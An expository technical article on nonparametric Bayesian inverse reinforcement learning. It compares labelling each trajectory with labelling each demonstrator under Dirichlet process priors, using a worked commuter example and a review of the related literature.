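# Clustering trajectories versus clustering demonstrators in nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning

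## What are reward types, and how can their number be inferred from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from records of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action to represent what the agent is after. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, intended IRL for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, list later applications, including estimating taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS data and inferring patients' preferences about the timing of liver transplants.

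The demonstrations usually come from many people, who may want different things. A reward type is a reward function that several demonstrations or several people share. Nonparametric IRL methods estimate the reward functions and the number of types together. They are called nonparametric because the analyst does not fix that number in advance.

### From rewards to choices

A sequence of choices is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), …, (s_H, a_H), where H is the number of steps. *A Survey of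 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the standard IRL problem as finding R, given the trajectories and every other part of the decision process. To keep the search manageable, analysts often assume that R is a weighted sum of a few known features, so they only have to find the weights.

In a hypothetical example, a commuter passes ten junctions on each trip and at each one takes either a quiet road or a fast road to the next. The states are the junctions, the actions are "quiet" and "fast", and a trajectory is one trip, with H = 10. The only feature is quietness, so the quiet road earns a reward of w and the fast road earns 0. The weight w is therefore the value of the quiet road minus the value of the time the fast road saves, and it can be negative.

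A commuter who always took the better road would be easy to model and unlike any real one. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with real navigation and driving data and described such data as inherently noisy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle the noise by making good actions more probable without making them certain. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The Boltzmann likelihood is then

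P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b open to the agent in state s. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes close to choosing the best action every time. (Ramachandran and Amir write α for this number, a letter that the literature on clustering uses for something else; β avoids the clash.) They also assume that the agent's way of choosing does not change over time or in response to earlier steps. Given the reward, the steps are then independent, and the likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its H choices.

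For the commuter the formula becomes very short. Both roads lead to the same junction, so everything that comes later adds the same amount to both Q-values and cancels. What remains is the probability p of taking the quiet road:

p = exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + 1).

The two true reward types in the example have weights of about 0.85 and −0.85, which give p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 when β = 1. The choices are independent given the type, so a particular trip with q quiet roads and 10 − q fast ones has probability p^q · (1 − p)^(10 − q).

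Behaviour never fully determines a reward function, because many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Arora and Doshi point out that even a reward of zero everywhere will do so. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, a zero reward makes every action equally probable, so a commuter's repeated choice of quiet roads is evidence against it. But β and w enter the commuter's formula only as a product, so doubling how much the commuter cares about quiet (w) and halving how reliably they choose (β) leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. For counting types, two rewards are usefully different only if they lead to different behaviour in the setting the analyst observed.

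That condition can fail by accident. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, simulated experts on a grid scattered with coloured objects. They designed one expert to seek blue and avoid red, but the grid contained no blue objects, so this expert only avoided red. Its trajectories overlapped heavily with those of an expert that sought black. With three experts in the data, the agreement between the inferred and true groupings was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a second grid, which contained all the relevant colours, it was 0.48.

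### One reward for a mixed group

The simplest way to model a pool of trips is to ignore the types and fit one reward to all the trips. Suppose that half the trips come from commuters with p = 0.7 and half from commuters with p = 0.3. Half of all choices are then quiet, so the best single fit is p = 0.5, which means w = 0. This fit describes a commuter with no preference, although every commuter in the pool has one.

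The fitted reward matches the overall share of quiet roads but not how the number of quiet roads varies from trip to trip. With p = 0.5, about 25% of trips would contain exactly five quiet roads, compared with 10% under the true mixture. About 5% would contain eight or more, compared with 19% under the true mixture.

Katupilla and Lakshminath call such a fit "an average that represents nobody", and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is motivated by the same problem. The commuter arithmetic supports this criticism better than Katupilla and Lakshminath's own experimental comparison does. With two types of expert in the data, their nonparametric method grouped all 20 trajectories correctly and the single-reward baseline scored 0, but any method that puts everything into one group scores 0 by construction. The error in the estimated reward weights was slightly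 lower for the single reward (1.194 against 1.355), though they computed it differently for the two methods.

The other extreme is to fit a separate reward to every trip, but Choi and Kim object that a single trajectory may hold too little data. Ten choices by a commuter with p = 0.7 give an estimate of p with a standard error of roughly 0.145, so trips by the same person will often seem to come from people with noticeably different tastes. Pooling only the trips that share a reward would help, but the analyst doesn't know which trips those are.

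### Mixture models

A mixture model treats the grouping as one more unknown. In a finite mixture there are K types with shares π₁, …, π_K that add up to one. Each item in the data draws a type label according to these shares, and the reward of that type then generates the item's choices. The probability of an item x is

P(x) = π₁·P(x | R₁) + … + π_K·P(x | R_K).

Suppose the item is one trip with seven quiet roads, and the two commuter types are equally common. The trip has probability 0.0022 under p = 0.7 and 0.000075 under p = 0.3, a ratio of about 30 to 1, so Bayes' rule gives a 97% chance that its label is the quiet-loving type. In practice the rewards are unknown too, so a fitting procedure has to alternate between assigning labels and re-estimating rewards.

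The analyst still has to supply K. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, describe the traditional remedy, which is to fit the mixture several times with different values of K and compare the results by a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The alternative is to fit one model in which the number of clusters is itself uncertain. (A cluster is a group of items to which a fitted model gives the same reward, whether or not any such type exists.)

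The Dirichlet process mixture does this, and one can reach it from the finite mixture in a few steps. Give the shares a symmetric Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, with all K of its parameters equal to α/K. Suppose that n − 1 items already have labels and that n_k of them carry label k. The next item then takes label k with probability

(n_k + α/K) / (n − 1 + α).

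As K grows without limit, the term α/K vanishes for any type that already has items. The probability of each empty type also approaches zero, but the number of empty types grows with K, so their combined probability approaches α / (n − 1 + α).

What is left is the Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from a picture of customers who enter a restaurant with an unlimited supply of tables and choose where to sit. The items are the customers and the clusters are the tables:

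- item n joins an existing cluster k with probability n_k / (n − 1 + α);
- item n opens a new cluster with probability α / (n − 1 + α).

The number α is the concentration parameter. A larger α makes new clusters more likely.

The Dirichlet process underlies this rule. Each draw from it is a discrete probability distribution over reward functions, so several items can draw exactly the same reward and form a cluster. A base distribution supplies the reward for each new cluster. Choi and Kim, for example, draw each reward weight from a normal distribution.

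### Seating five items by hand

The table shows one possible sequence of events for α = 1, with the clusters named A and B in the order they open.

| Item | Already seated | Probabilities | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nobody | new cluster 1 | opens A |
| 2 | A: 1 | A 1/2, new 1/2 | joins A |
| 3 | A: 2 | A 2/3, new 1/3 | opens B |
| 4 | A: 2, B: 1 | A 2/4, B 1/4, new 1/4 | joins A |
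| 5 | A: 3, B: 1 | A 3/5, B 1/5, new 1/5 | joins B |

The probability of this seating is the product of the five steps, 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/60. Gershman and Blei derive a formula that gives the same answer without following the order of arrival. For n items in K clusters of sizes N₁, …, N_K, the probability of the grouping is

α^K · (N₁ − 1)! · … · (N_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)].

In this example the formula gives 2!·1!/120, which is again 1/60. It depends only on the number of clusters and their sizes, so the order of arrival doesn't affect the probability. If the two members of B had arrived before the three members of A, the steps would have been 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, with the same product. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It lets a computer remove any item and reassign it to a cluster as though it had arrived last.

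By the same formula, a larger α makes it less likely that all five items share one cluster. The chance is 1/5 when α = 1 and 1/35 when α = 3.

The restaurant rule alone ignores what the items contain. The mixture multiplies each option's weight under that rule by the probability of the item's data under that option. Suppose cluster A has three items and p = 0.7, cluster B has two items and p = 0.3, and the sixth item is a single trip with seven quiet roads. The restaurant rule gives chances of 3/6 for A, 2/6 for B and 1/6 for a new cluster. The trip has probability 0.0022 under A's reward and 0.000075 under B's. A new cluster's reward is unknown, so the analyst averages the trip's probability over all possible rewards, weighted by the base distribution. If that distribution spreads p evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.00076. Multiplying and rescaling gives 88% for A, 2% for B and 10%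 for a new cluster.

A sampling algorithm repeats this step for every item over many rounds, updating the clusters' rewards in between. The proportion of rounds that end with two clusters, for example, estimates the probability, under the model's assumptions, that the data contain two types. Gershman and Blei warn that finding clusters of response times in psychology doesn't show that corresponding mental processes exist, and that showing this takes further experiments. The same warning applies to clusters of rewards.

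### What takes a seat?

One assumption, about what counts as a customer, is easy to overlook because the restaurant rule works the same way whatever the customers are. Suppose that twenty commuters each record five trips. The analyst can treat the trips as customers, which gives 100 customers with ten choices each, or the commuters, which gives 20 customers with fifty choices each. The data are the same either way, but the number of customers changes, and with it the number of clusters expected under the prior and the amount of evidence per customer.

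Clustering trajectories and clustering demonstrators both have precedents. Choi and Kim cluster trajectories and assume no information about which agent produced each one. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry*, a 2013 paper on fitting models of decision-making, puts the infinite mixture of a group model "on the subject level rather than the observed data level".

It is not obvious whether to cluster trips or commuters. A preference for quiet roads sounds like a trait of a person, which favors clustering commuters, but a commuter might want quiet on some mornings and speed on others. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes a similar case, in which people sorting onions on a real processing line alternated between picking up single onions to inspect them and rolling many at once to expose more of their surface. The paper models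 these two techniques as two reward functions, so a single label would not fit a worker who uses both.

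## What do the two models assume about one person's trajectories?

N people each record M trajectories, and x_ij is trajectory j of person i. Each type k has a reward R_k, which both models draw independently from a base distribution G₀. In both, a trajectory of type k has probability P(x_ij | R_k), the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of its H choices. The models differ only in how they assign types to trajectories.

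In the per-trajectory model:

- a Chinese restaurant process with concentration α seats all N·M trajectories, and the table where x_ij sits is its label z_ij;
- the person then chooses the steps of x_ij under the reward of type z_ij.

In the per-person model:

- a Chinese restaurant process with concentration α seats the N people, and the table where person i sits is the label c_i;
- the person then chooses the steps of all M trajectories under the reward of type c_i.

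The two models differ in the prior probability that two trips by the same person share a reward. The second customer in the restaurant joins the first with probability 1/(1 + α), and the same holds for any two customers because the order of arrival doesn't matter. With α = 1, the per-trajectory model gives any two trips a 50% chance of sharing a reward, whether they were made by one commuter or by two strangers. The per-person model also gives the strangers' trips a 50% chance, but it gives the commuter's own trips a 100% chance. Neither model can express the belief that a commuter usually, but not always, wants the same thing.

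The models also allow different groupings. Four trips can be sorted into groups in 15 ways. If two commuters made two trips each, the per-trajectory model gives all 15 some prior probability, while the per-person model allows only the two that keep each commuter's trips together (everything in one group, or one group per commuter). For twenty commuters with five trips each, the per-trajectory model allows about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ groupings and the per-person model about 5 × 10¹³.

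Discarding the groupings that split someone's trips doesn't turn the per-trajectory model into the per-person model. With α = 1, the per-trajectory model gives a prior probability of 1/4 to a single group of four trips and 1/24 to one group per commuter. After the other 13 groupings are discarded, the prior odds are still 6 to 1 in favour of a single type. In the per-person model, the restaurant's customers are the two commuters instead of the four trips, and each of the two groupings has a probability of 1/2. The likelihood of the data under a given grouping is the same in both models, so this difference comes entirely from whether the customers are trips or commuters.

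### The label updates

The sampling algorithm takes one customer at a time out of the restaurant and seats it again. In the per-trajectory model the customer is a trip. If n_k of the other trips sit in cluster k, the probabilities for the new label are

P(z_ij = k | all else) ∝ n_k · P(x_ij | R_k) for an existing cluster k,

P(z_ij = new | all else) ∝ α · ∫ P(x_ij | R) dG₀(R).

The integral is the trip's average probability over all the rewards in the base distribution. In the per-person model the customer is a person, who brings along all M trajectories. If m_k of the other people sit in cluster k, the probabilities are

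P(c_i = k | all else) ∝ m_k · P(x_i1 | R_k) · … · P(x_iM | R_k) for an existing cluster k,

P(c_i = new | all else) ∝ α · ∫ P(x_i1 | R) · … · P(x_iM | R) dG₀(R).

In the last line, the product is inside the integral because a person who starts a new cluster has one unknown reward rather than M.

When M = 1, each product has a single factor and there are as many people as trajectories, so the two models are identical. The value of M therefore affects how to interpret clusters in applied work. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a study that sorted students into subtypes with a trajectory-clustering form of IRL. Those subtypes are groups of students only if each student contributed exactly one trajectory; otherwise they are groups of sessions, and one student can appear in more than one subtype.

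The two updates take about the same amount of computation, since both use the probability of every trajectory under every reward. A programmer can change the first into the second just by adding up each person's log-probabilities before drawing the label.

### A commuter with one odd trip

In the earlier example of two commuter types, with p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, suppose the analyst already knows both rewards and that the types are equally common. One commuter makes five trips of ten choices each. Four trips have seven quiet roads each, and the other trip has four.

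Every quiet choice favours the quiet-loving type by 7 to 3, and every fast choice favours the other type by the same ratio. The odds that a trip with q quiet roads belongs to the quiet-loving type are therefore (7/3)^(2q − 10) to 1. These odds are about 30 to 1 for each trip with seven quiet roads and about 0.18 to 1 for the trip with four, which gives that trip a probability of about 0.16 of belonging to the quiet-loving type.

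If each trip has its own label, the odd trip has a 16% probability of belonging to the quiet-loving type, no matter what the commuter did on the other four. The most probable set of labels, at 74%, assigns the four similar trips to the quiet-loving type and the odd one to the other type. The probability that all five trips belong to the quiet-loving type is only 14%.

If the commuter has one label, the five ratios multiply to (7/3)^14, or about 140,000 to 1 in favour of the quiet-loving type. Without the odd trip, the product would have been about 770,000 to 1. The trip still counts as evidence against that type, but the model can't give it a different label from the commuter's other trips.

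The result is much the same when a Chinese restaurant process sets the prior weights of the clusters. Suppose that cluster A has p = 0.7, cluster B has p = 0.3, α = 1, and the base distribution of p is uniform between 0 and 1. In the per-trajectory model, 50 of the other 99 trips are in A and 49 are in B. In the per-person model, 10 of the other 19 commuters are in A and 9 are in B. Each cell of the table gives the prior weight times the likelihood, followed by the resulting probability.

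| Option | Seating the odd trip alone | Seating the commuter with all five trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join A | 50 × 0.000175 → 16% | 10 × 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ → 97.5% |
| Join B | 49 × 0.000953 → 84% | 9 × 3.0 × 10⁻²⁰ → 0.0006% |
| Open a new cluster | 1 × 0.000433 → 1% | 1 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ → 2.5% |

For the commuter as a whole, A's main competitor is now a new cluster rather than B. The commuter took 32 quiet roads out of 50, a share of 0.64, and a new reward could fit that share a little better than p = 0.7 does. The placement of the integral also matters here, because averaging each trip's likelihood separately and then multiplying the averages would make the new cluster's likelihood about eight times too small.

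The choices are independent given the reward, so the per-person model treats five trips of ten choices like one trip of fifty, and only the total of 32 quiet roads matters. A commuter whose trips had 10, 10, 10, 2 and 0 quiet roads would have the same total, so the odds for the quiet-loving type would again be 140,000 to 1, even though the last trip alone favours the other type by about 4,800 to 1. Because the model assumes one reward for all five trips, it rules out in advance that such a pattern reflects a change in what the commuter wants.

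The per-trajectory model has a limitation too, because it cannot learn about a particular person. Before the commuter's sixth trip, it puts both types at 50%, as it would for a stranger, so it predicts quiet roads half the time, while the per-person model predicts them 70% of the time. Choi and Kim's formula for the reward behind a new trajectory has the same limitation, because it applies the restaurant rule to the trajectories and has no term that depends on who is acting.

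### Methods that label trajectories

Most IRL methods for mixed data cluster trajectories. In Arora and Doshi's definition of the problem, the input is a mixture of trajectories from one or several experts, and the output is a set of reward functions, each paired with the subset of trajectories it may have generated.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) motivates clustering trajectories with the example of a single driver who is trying to get to the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another. Knowing who is driving does not reveal the purpose of a particular drive, so each drive needs its own label.

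They take K as given and fit the mixture by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability that a trajectory belongs to type k. It multiplies the type's current share by the Boltzmann probabilities of all the actions in the trajectory, then rescales so the probabilities over the K types sum to one. This is the same as the per-trajectory update, except that it uses the type's share instead of the cluster size and keeps the probabilities instead of drawing a label at random. The second step sets each type's share to its average probability over all trajectories and refits each type's reward by gradient ascent, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to that type.

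Choi and Kim remove the need to supply K and assume that the reward stays fixed within a trajectory. Their data are anonymous, but they also give a reason to cluster trajectories rather than agents when the agents are known: one agent's reward "may change depending on the situation".

Their sampler avoids the integral in the new-cluster formula. For each trajectory, it proposes a label from the restaurant rule alone, and if the label is a new cluster, it draws that cluster's reward from the base distribution. It then divides the trajectory's likelihood under the proposed reward by its likelihood under the current one. If this ratio is at least 1, the sampler accepts the move. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the ratio. After going through all the trajectories, it shifts each cluster's reward slightly in the direction that improves the fit, adds random noise, and applies a similar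 acceptance test.

In the commuter example, this sampler would always accept a proposal to move the odd trip from A to B, and would accept the reverse move 18% of the time. A per-person version would accept a proposal to move all the commuter's trips from A to B about once in 140,000 tries.

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combine the restaurant rule with EM. A trajectory can belong partly to several clusters, so a cluster's size is a sum of probabilities rather than a whole number. They also assume one fixed reward per trajectory. They expect several rewards in the data because analysts often pool many users, since one traveller's routes over a week may be too few to learn from, and because people may be inconsistent, for example due to short attention spans.

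The first of these is a reason to pool data across people, which the per-person model also does, but not a reason to ignore which routes came from the same traveller. Inconsistency is a better argument for labelling each trajectory separately, provided that the person's reward actually changes. If a tired driver only makes more mistakes, the Boltzmann likelihood already has a parameter that can account for them.

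Newer methods still cluster trajectories. Katupilla and Lakshminath refer to experts, but their update multiplies the number of trajectories in a cluster by the likelihood of a single trajectory. They simulated ten trajectories for each type, and their sampler would work the same way whether one expert or ten had produced them. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the restaurant rule to unlabelled demonstrations. It uses one neural network to compute reward features for all the types and a smaller network for each type.

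Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers, group similar summaries without fixing the number of groups, and only then infer rewards by running ordinary IRL on each group. The training pulls together the summaries of two slightly altered copies of the same trajectory and pushes them away from the summaries of every other trajectory in the batch. The method therefore does more than ignore who the driver was, because it pushes apart two drives by the same driver just as it does drives by different drivers.

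All these methods still assume that some choices share a reward. In the commuter example, a single choice favours one type by only 7 to 3, but a whole trip favours it by 30 to 1 because the model assumes that all ten choices share a reward. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, drop that assumption and let several rewards generate one trajectory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) gives every step its own label, with K fixed, and infers the labels partly from other observations that accompany the steps. Clustering trajectories therefore means assuming that one reward lasts for a whole trajectory, and the per-person model extends that assumption across all of a person's trajectories.

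### Methods that label people

*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta et al., 2020) assumes that the analyst knows which expert produced each trajectory. Each expert i has a set of trajectories D_i and one type label. The labels are fitted by EM, whose E-step multiplies each type's share by the likelihood of the whole set D_i. This is the per-person update with a fixed K, except that the likelihood is not a product of Boltzmann probabilities.

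Ramponi and colleagues wanted a method that needs no model of the environment. Their method relies on the fact that if an expert already acts optimally for some reward, small changes to the expert's behaviour bring no gain under that reward. They first fit a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, to an expert's trajectories. They then estimate from the same trajectories how small changes to the policy would alter the expected total of each reward feature. They use this estimate to calculate the apparent gain under any candidate reward. Because the estimate is noisy, even the true reward will usually show some gain, so they score each candidate by how much noise it would take to account for that gain.

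They treat the noise as normally distributed, with a variance that shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, so for a given apparent gain, the log-likelihood penalty is proportional to the number of trajectories. An expert with many trajectories gets a more certain label, much as the commuter did when the five ratios were multiplied together.

Their simulations give a good reason for grouping experts. Three experts wanted to reach a goal without stepping in puddles, but one set off upwards, another downwards, and the third chose between the two at random. The method could not recover the right reward weights from the first expert's trajectories alone, but it could when it combined them with the second expert's. It also sorted the experts more accurately than the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. But the two methods infer rewards in different ways, and the older one needed a simplified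 set of actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping experts rather than trajectories.

Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts, with K = 3, to infer what led each account to repost a message. One cluster contained a bot, a company and two human-resources managers, which is a plausible group, though the true types are unknown. Each account left a continuous record of decisions, which the researchers cut into trajectories of ten steps to suit one of their features. Cutting every twenty steps instead would have halved the number of customers in the restaurant if each trajectory had its own label, but with one label per account there are 14 customers wherever the cuts fall.

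Mone and colleagues list this work among the EM methods, all of which they describe as clustering trajectories. The experts' trajectories do end up in clusters, but the description leaves out that all of an expert's trajectories must go into the same cluster.

Ramponi and colleagues name a nonparametric version as future work. No published IRL method seems to combine one label per person with an open number of types. The closest model comes from the economics of choice. In *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice*, Krueger, Vij and Rashidi (2018) give each person one label for a whole series of choices and use a Dirichlet process to leave the number of types open. They apply the model to motorists' choice of routes and cite similar models of consumer behaviour from as early as 2004.

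The formula for a single choice has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann likelihood, but it uses an option's immediate value where IRL uses its long-run value Q. Both formulas fit the commuter example because the later rewards cancel. Problems where today's action changes tomorrow's options would require replacing the immediate values with Q-values, which means solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. The label update would not change.

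Krueger and colleagues found that their model predicted motorists' choices better than a latent class model, in which the analyst fixes the number of types. Both models give each person one label, so this result supports leaving the number of types open but is not evidence about whether to label people or trips.

Studies of stated preferences also cluster people. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process mixture to group people by their film preferences, and finds clusters of 124 and 82 people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups 30 users, each of whom gave 50 pieces of feedback, and learns one reward model per group. It pools feedback within groups because a model trained on one user's feedback alone is unstable.

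The table covers the methods that infer rewards or tastes from observed choices.

| Method | What gets a label | Number of types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* | each step | fixed |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | each trajectory | fixed |
| Choi and Kim | each trajectory | inferred |
| Rajasekaran and colleagues | each trajectory | inferred |
| Arora and colleagues | each trajectory | inferred |
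| *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | each trajectory | inferred |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath | each trajectory | inferred |
| Mone and colleagues | each trajectory | inferred |
| Ramponi and colleagues | each person | fixed |
| Krueger and colleagues | each person (no planning) | inferred |

### The best case for each unit

When the data are anonymous, the analyst has to label trajectories rather than demonstrators. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues mention surveillance in a train station, where some people come to travel and others to pick someone up. If the camera can't recognise faces, the analyst can't tell whether two visits were made by the same person.

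When the analyst knows who produced each trajectory, labeling trajectories works best for a person whose aim changes between trajectories but not within them, provided each trajectory is long enough to reveal the aim. The driver who shops one day and rushes to work the next fits this description well. The onion sorters described by Arora and colleagues fit it less well because they interleaved their two techniques in one stream of work. A single label per trajectory is right for them only if the analyst cuts the stream where the technique changes. Arora and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot, not on the human sorters, with one reward function for each technique.

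Most experiments with models that cluster trajectories have not included a person whose preferences change. In Choi and Kim's tests, each simulated driver or game player had one set of preferences throughout, so a per-person model would have been correct for those data. The researchers withheld the identities from the model and used them to score the clusters.

The case for labelling people is strongest when the analyst knows the identities, each person has several short trajectories, and the reward represents something stable, such as how much a motorist dislikes a busy road. A single trip is then weak evidence, like the odd trip with four quiet roads, but the person's trips together can be decisive. Stability matters because the per-person model has no label that could record a change.

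## How does the choice change the number of types inferred?

The Chinese restaurant process gives the two models different expected numbers of types before the analyst looks at any data. The expected number of clusters for n items is the sum of each item's probability of opening a new one:

E(number of clusters) = α/α + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + n − 1).

When α = 1, the expected number of clusters for n items is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58. Each new item is less likely than the last to start a new cluster, so the expected number grows slowly, but without limit. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, give the same formula and describe its growth as proportional to α·ln(n/α). When n is much larger than α, doubling n adds about 0.7α to the expected number of clusters.

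If twenty commuters record ten trips each and α = 1, the expected number of types is 3.6 when the commuters are the customers and 5.9 when the trips are. The gap of 2.3 is close to ln 10. With M trips per person, the gap approaches α·ln M as the number of people grows. The table shows how the expected number of types depends on α and the number of trips.

| Customers in the restaurant | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
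| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 commuters, any number of trips each | 2.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 trips (5 each) | 3.3 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| 200 trips (10 each) | 3.6 | 5.9 | 19.1 |
| 1,000 trips (50 each) | 4.4 | 7.5 | 27.0 |

The prior probability of a small number of types changes even more. With α = 1, the chance that all n items share one type is 1/n, which is 5% for twenty commuters and 0.5% for their 200 trips. The chance of exactly two types is 18% for the commuters and 3% for the trips.

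An analyst who switches from clustering commuters to clustering trips and leaves α at 1 therefore changes the prior on the number of types as well as the unit. Lowering α to 0.5 brings the prior expected number of types for 200 trips back to 3.6. The two models would still allow different groupings, but comparing them would no longer mix up the effect of the unit with that of a larger expected number of types.

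The first row of the table doesn't depend on how many trips each commuter makes, because each commuter is one customer in the per-person model, and another trip only makes that customer's label more certain. In the per-trajectory model, another trip adds a customer, which may start a new cluster.

Data can move the inferred number of clusters far from its prior expectation. Katupilla and Lakshminath used α = 5 for their 20 simulated trajectories, which gives an expected count of 8.5, and their main run ended with the correct two clusters. However, the prior still affects the number of clusters no matter how much data there is.

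### Why small extra clusters persist

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, studied a simple case in which all the data come from one normal distribution with a variance of 1, so the correct number of clusters is one. The model is a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with that same variance. They proved that the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the data accumulate.

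In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (2013), the same two statisticians argue that the main cause is the sizes of the clusters, rather than the more obvious growth of the expected count. For a given number of clusters, the restaurant rule strongly favours lopsided groupings. If 100 trips fall into two clusters, there is a 20% prior chance that one cluster holds a single trip, and a 45% chance that it holds five or fewer.

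The commuter example shows why the data don't remove these small clusters. Suppose that all n trips come from the quiet-loving type, with p = 0.7. One grouping puts every trip in a single cluster, and another moves one trip into a cluster of its own. By the formula for the probability of a grouping, moving a particular trip multiplies the prior probability by α/(n − 1). Any of the n trips could be moved, so the groupings with one trip moved out together have about α times the prior probability of the single cluster.

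Moving a typical trip to a new cluster makes the fit about three times worse. A trip with seven quiet roads out of ten has a probability of 27% if p = 0.7, but only 9% in a new cluster, where p could be anything between 0 and 1 and the eleven possible totals are equally likely. But the quiet-loving type also produces some unusual trips, and moving one of those can improve the fit. For example, a trip with four quiet roads has a probability of 3.7% if p = 0.7 and 9% in a new cluster.

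On average, these losses and gains cancel. The ratio for a trip with q quiet roads is (1/11)/P(q), and such trips occur with frequency P(q), so the average ratio over the eleven possible values of q is 11 × 1/11 = 1. With unlimited trips, the posterior odds for one split-off trip against a single cluster are therefore α to 1, the same as the prior odds.

Similar arithmetic gives odds of α/2 for a split-off pair, α/3 for a trio, and so on. The sum of this series grows without limit, so the probability of a single cluster approaches 0, though very slowly. Miller and Harrison's proof for the normal distribution relies on the same series.

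The per-person model's behavior depends on how the data grow. The next table gives approximate posterior odds for moving one customer out of a single cluster when all the commuters really are of one type and α = 1. The calculation assumes that the totals of quiet roads are distributed as the type's probabilities predict.

| Data, all from one type | Odds for splitting off one trip | Odds for splitting off one commuter |
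| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 commuters, 5 trips each | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 commuters, 50 trips each | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 200 commuters, 5 trips each | 0.85 | 0.4 |

More trips from the same twenty commuters raise the odds of a false split in the per-trajectory model but lower them in the per-person model. In the per-person model, a commuter of the common type with 500 recorded choices closely resembles the others, and a new cluster with an unknown p would explain such precise data poorly. The odds there fall in proportion to 1/√M, so for a fixed group of people the false splits eventually disappear. Recruiting more commuters raises the odds in both models because it adds customers in both. Miller and Harrison's result is therefore a concern when the per-trajectory model has many trajectories or the per-person model has many people.

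This advantage of the per-person model depends on people of the same type being exactly alike. If one quiet-loving commuter has p = 0.65 and another has p = 0.75, their records differ by about three standard errors after 38 trips each, and a model with one reward per cluster will start to separate them. With enough trips per person, every small difference in taste becomes detectable, and the number of clusters approaches the number of people. The model would then count distinct rewards correctly, but the analyst would learn little about broad types.

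### Do the theorems cover likelihoods computed by planning?

The standard examples in this literature are normal distributions and simple counts, whose likelihoods are short formulas. In IRL, evaluating a trajectory under each candidate reward requires first solving a planning problem. Despite this difference, Choi and Kim's model appears to fall under the general theorem that Miller and Harrison proved for Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed α.

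One of the theorem's sufficient conditions covers any data that can take only finitely many values, provided that each value has a positive probability when averaged over the base distribution. A decision process with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many trajectories of a given length. The Boltzmann likelihood gives every action a positive probability under every reward, so every possible trajectory has a positive average probability. The theorem does not depend on how the probabilities are computed.

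Miller and Harrison don't discuss IRL, so this is an inference from their theorem. The same reasoning applies to a per-person model when the number of people grows and everyone contributes the same number of trajectories, but not when a fixed group of people keeps adding trajectories, which is the case where the false splits disappeared in the commuter example.

The theorem also does not establish how large the error is. It guarantees only that the posterior probability of the true number will not settle at 1, so a model that kept that probability at 95%, however much data it was given, would satisfy it.

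### How large is the excess in practice?

Simulations suggest that Dirichlet process mixtures infer a few more clusters than the data contain. *Beyond point estimation* (2025) reports fitting one, with α fixed at 1, to data from four normal components. Over 10,000 posterior samples, the median number of clusters was 7, and the range was 3 to 15.

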